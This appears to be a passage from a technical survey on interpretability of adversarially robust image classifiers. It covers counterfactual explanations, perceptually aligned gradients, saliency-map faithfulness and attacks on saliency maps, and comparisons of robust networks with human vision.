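Counterfactuals for "white shark" often contained a grid instead of a shark, whereas those for "tiger shark" contained a shark. Many training photographs of white sharks show the bars of a diver's cage. Counterfactuals can reveal this error without test images of white sharks, which a saliency map would require.

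*Feature-level perturbations* make the search more direct. Stephen Casper and colleagues (2022) perturbed the internal activations of an image generator to insert an object or texture into a photograph instead of faint noise. They optimised the perturbation to cause a chosen wrong label while keeping the inserted feature realistic and unlike the target class. The user then guesses which visible property causes the error and pastes in a natural photograph that has it. If the pasted photograph also causes the error, this supports the explanation with evidence that doesn't depend on the generator.

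Another way to interpret a network is to simplify its last layer. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) gave a robust ResNet-50 a new last layer that used about 39 features per class on average, and the resulting network had 57.65% accuracy. In 26% of its misclassifications (5,673 images), a single feature was enough to account for the error, though it was not always the same feature. A user can visualise that feature and look for a pattern that does not belong to the class. The paper also describes a test, similar to the watermark experiment, in which the user cuts such a pattern out of one image and pastes it into images of other classes.

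### Why robust gradients look meaningful

A model has perceptually aligned gradients if following its input gradients adds features that people recognise as belonging to the target class. There is no standard numerical test for this. Most researchers run a targeted attack with a large perturbation budget and judge the resulting images by eye.

Randomised smoothing can also produce such gradients without adversarial training, as Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*. The underlying network was trained on images with Gaussian noise and never on adversarial examples. They estimated the smoothed gradient by averaging the gradients at 20 noisy copies of the image. A targeted attack using this gradient, with an l_2 budget of 40, produced recognisable parts of the target class. At a noise level of 1, it tended to produce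 a single object, while at 0.25 it scattered features across the image. Averaging probably accounts for part of the effect because it removes noise from the gradient, so the finding applies to the smoothed classifier as a whole.

Other evidence suggests a general connection between robustness and interpretable gradients. According to Khan and colleagues, Ross and Doshi-Velez found in 2018 that penalising large input gradients during training made the gradients easier to interpret, and people rated the resulting misclassifications as more plausible. Aggarwal and colleagues reported in 2020 that aligned gradients also appear after adversarial training with small perturbation budgets. A user who only wants readable pictures may therefore not need a highly robust model, which usually has lower clean accuracy.

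Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse direction by training for alignment without showing the network any perturbed images. Their objective is

loss(x, y) + λ × Σ_k (1 − cos(gradient of z_k, g_k))

Here cos is the cosine similarity, and g_k is a direction that should make the image look more like class k. The simplest choices for g_k point from x to one arbitrary training image of class k, or to the average image of that class. The best choice came from a diffusion model. By Bayes' rule,

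gradient of ln p(k | x) = gradient of ln p(x | k) − gradient of ln p(x)

and diffusion models can estimate both terms on the right for noisy images. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack as the test.

| Training | Clean | l_2 budget 0.5 | l_infinity budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
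| Gradients towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial training, l_2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial training, l_infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Training for alignment produced robustness. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion gradients gave 65.96% robust accuracy at an l_2 budget of 0.5, compared with 46.04% for l_2 adversarial training. Adding the alignment term to TRADES raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 from 43.54% to 45.78%.

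It is less clear that human-like gradients caused the robustness. A gradient that always points towards one arbitrary photograph of a cat only crudely captures what makes an image look like a cat, yet training for such gradients produced most of the l_2 robustness. Any training that makes gradients vary smoothly from one image to the next might have a similar effect. A useful control would be to train the gradients to match directions that vary just as smoothly but mean nothing to people.

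In 2023, Suraj Srinivas, Sebastian Bordt and Himabindu Lakkaraju proposed that robust models have more interpretable gradients because they are less sensitive to changes that make an image look unnatural. Natural images form a small part of the space of all images. This part is often called the data manifold, and most directions from a natural image lead away from it. Suppose a network's score has a slope of 2 along the manifold and 5 in a direction that leaves it. The gradient (2, 5) points mostly off the manifold, so following it adds meaningless patterns. If robust training reduces the second slope to 0.1, the gradient becomes (2, 0.1) and points almost entirely towards other natural-looking images.

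On this account, the network has to be more robust off the manifold than along it. A network with too little robustness has a noisy gradient, while too much robustness also stops it responding to meaningful changes. Srinivas and colleagues found a good correlation between off-manifold robustness and alignment under adversarial training, randomised smoothing and gradient penalties. The account explains why such different methods have similar effects. Nobody knows the manifold of real photographs exactly, so tests on photographs have to approximate it.

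### Whether a readable picture is a faithful one

A saliency map can look sensible and still misrepresent how the network reached its decision. Harshay Shah, Prateek Jain and Praneeth Netrapalli (2021) tested saliency maps by using each one to rank an image's pixels. They then trained some new models on images that kept only the highest-ranked pixels, and others on images that kept only the lowest-ranked. If a map marks the pixels that carry information about the class, the first group should be more accurate. The gradients of robust models passed this test, while those of standard models could fail it badly.

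They also built a dataset in which it was known which part of each image determined the label. One half of the image contained a handwritten digit and the other an uninformative pattern, in random order. A standard network's gradients highlighted both halves, while a robust network's gradients mostly highlighted the digit. The standard network has to be able to detect digits in either half, so its output can be sensitive to changes in the half that is currently uninformative. Its gradients correctly measure that sensitivity, but they are misleading about which pixels determined the decision.

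This is good evidence for preferring the gradients of robust models, and it goes beyond how the gradients look. But the test concerns which pixels carry information about the class, and a network could ignore some of those pixels.

An attacker can also target the explanation itself. In 2017 Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou searched for small perturbations that changed a saliency map as much as possible without changing the predicted label. The perturbed images looked the same as the originals but had very different maps. To see how this can happen, suppose the score for a two-pixel image is 2 × max(x_1, x_2), with x_1 = 0.51 and x_2 = 0.50. The gradient is (2, 0), so the saliency map marks only the first pixel. Raising x_2 to 0.52 changes the score only from 1.02 to 1.04, but the gradient becomes (0, 2) and the map marks only the second pixel.

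Networks of rectifiers contain many such switches, so a label that resists perturbations does not guarantee a stable explanation. Anyone who relies on saliency maps as evidence, such as an auditor, should check whether the maps stay similar when the image changes slightly.

### Comparing robust models with people

Asking people to identify the results of inversion tests how humanlike a network's representations are. In a 2023 *Nature Neuroscience* study, Jenelle Feather and colleagues generated model metamers, which are inputs with nearly the same activations as a natural image or sound at a chosen layer. They asked people to assign each image metamer to one of 16 categories. People often could not recognise metamers from the later layers, although the network treated them as equivalent to the original.

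Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but not fully recognisable. Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people could not recognise, so each network seems to ignore its own set of differences, which the task does not require it to ignore. Networks that resisted adversarial attacks better did not always have more recognisable metamers, so a robustness score cannot replace the test with people. A robust network's representation can therefore preserve much of what people see, as the inversion pictures of Engstrom and colleagues suggest, and still ignore differences that matter to people.

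Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo (2023) found that perturbations generated using standard networks hardly affected how people categorised images, while perturbations of the same limited size generated using robust networks strongly disrupted people's answers and could steer them towards a chosen category. This is more direct evidence of a link with human vision than researchers' own judgements of resemblance, because the network's gradient predicted how people's answers would change.

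Gaziv and colleagues show that robust networks respond to some changes that also affect people, while Feather and colleagues show that these networks do not respond to other changes that people notice. A robust network can therefore share important sensitivities with people without categorising images as they do. The 2026 study of eleven robust ImageNet classifiers, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, reports the same limit.

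### Explaining the model in use

Most image classifiers in use are not adversarially trained, and a picture made with a robust network does not explain them. The two kinds of network may use different features, which is often why the picture is readable, and they can differ greatly in accuracy.

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) tries to explain standard networks directly. A diffusion model starts from a partly noised copy of a photograph and removes the noise in steps, while the classifier's gradient steers the image towards the target class and a distance term keeps it close to the original. When this method alone was applied to a standard Swin transformer, it produced a barely changed picture of a ladybird that the network classified as a "weevil" with very high confidence.

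They therefore bring in the gradient of a robust network. If it lies within 30° of the standard network's gradient, they use it as it is. Otherwise they rotate it towards the standard gradient until the angle is 30°. The direction is then

0.87 × (direction of the standard gradient) + 0.5 × (part of the robust gradient at right angles to it, scaled to length 1)

A small enough step in this direction raises the standard network's score for the target class. The resulting images showed clear changes, and the standard network classified them with high confidence.

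This makes the picture a valid counterfactual, since the standard network does change its prediction, but it doesn't show that the visible changes caused the new prediction. The first part of the direction is the kind of noise-like pattern that fools a standard network by itself, while much of what a person can see may come from the robust network and the diffusion model. Augustin and colleagues observed that three standard networks all seemed to rely on roofs and towers to recognise churches and stupas (Buddhist shrines). But the three explanations used the same robust network and diffusion model, which could also account for the agreement.

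The quantitative evidence does not settle this, because it comes from a classifier that was already robust and needed no second gradient. In a study with 20 people, 62.0% of the diffusion counterfactuals showed meaningful changes, compared with 48.4% of the l_1.5 counterfactuals. A direct test would train one standard network on data with a known false association, such as a watermark that appears only with one class, and another on data without it. If the method works, its explanations should reveal the watermark only for the first network.

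Until such tests exist, someone who has to explain a standard model should treat pictures from a robust network as hypotheses about that model, and check them by adding or removing the suspected feature in real photographs. This check works for any image classifier and doesn't require its gradients.

A designer who can still choose the model can instead use a prototype classifier, as Khan and colleagues do. It assigns an input to the class of the nearest stored example, so that example explains the decision. For photographs, a deep network must first turn each image into a list of features, and the classifier measures distances between these lists. Without a limit on how much the network can enlarge a small change, an invisible change to the image can make a completely different example the nearest one and so change the explanation.
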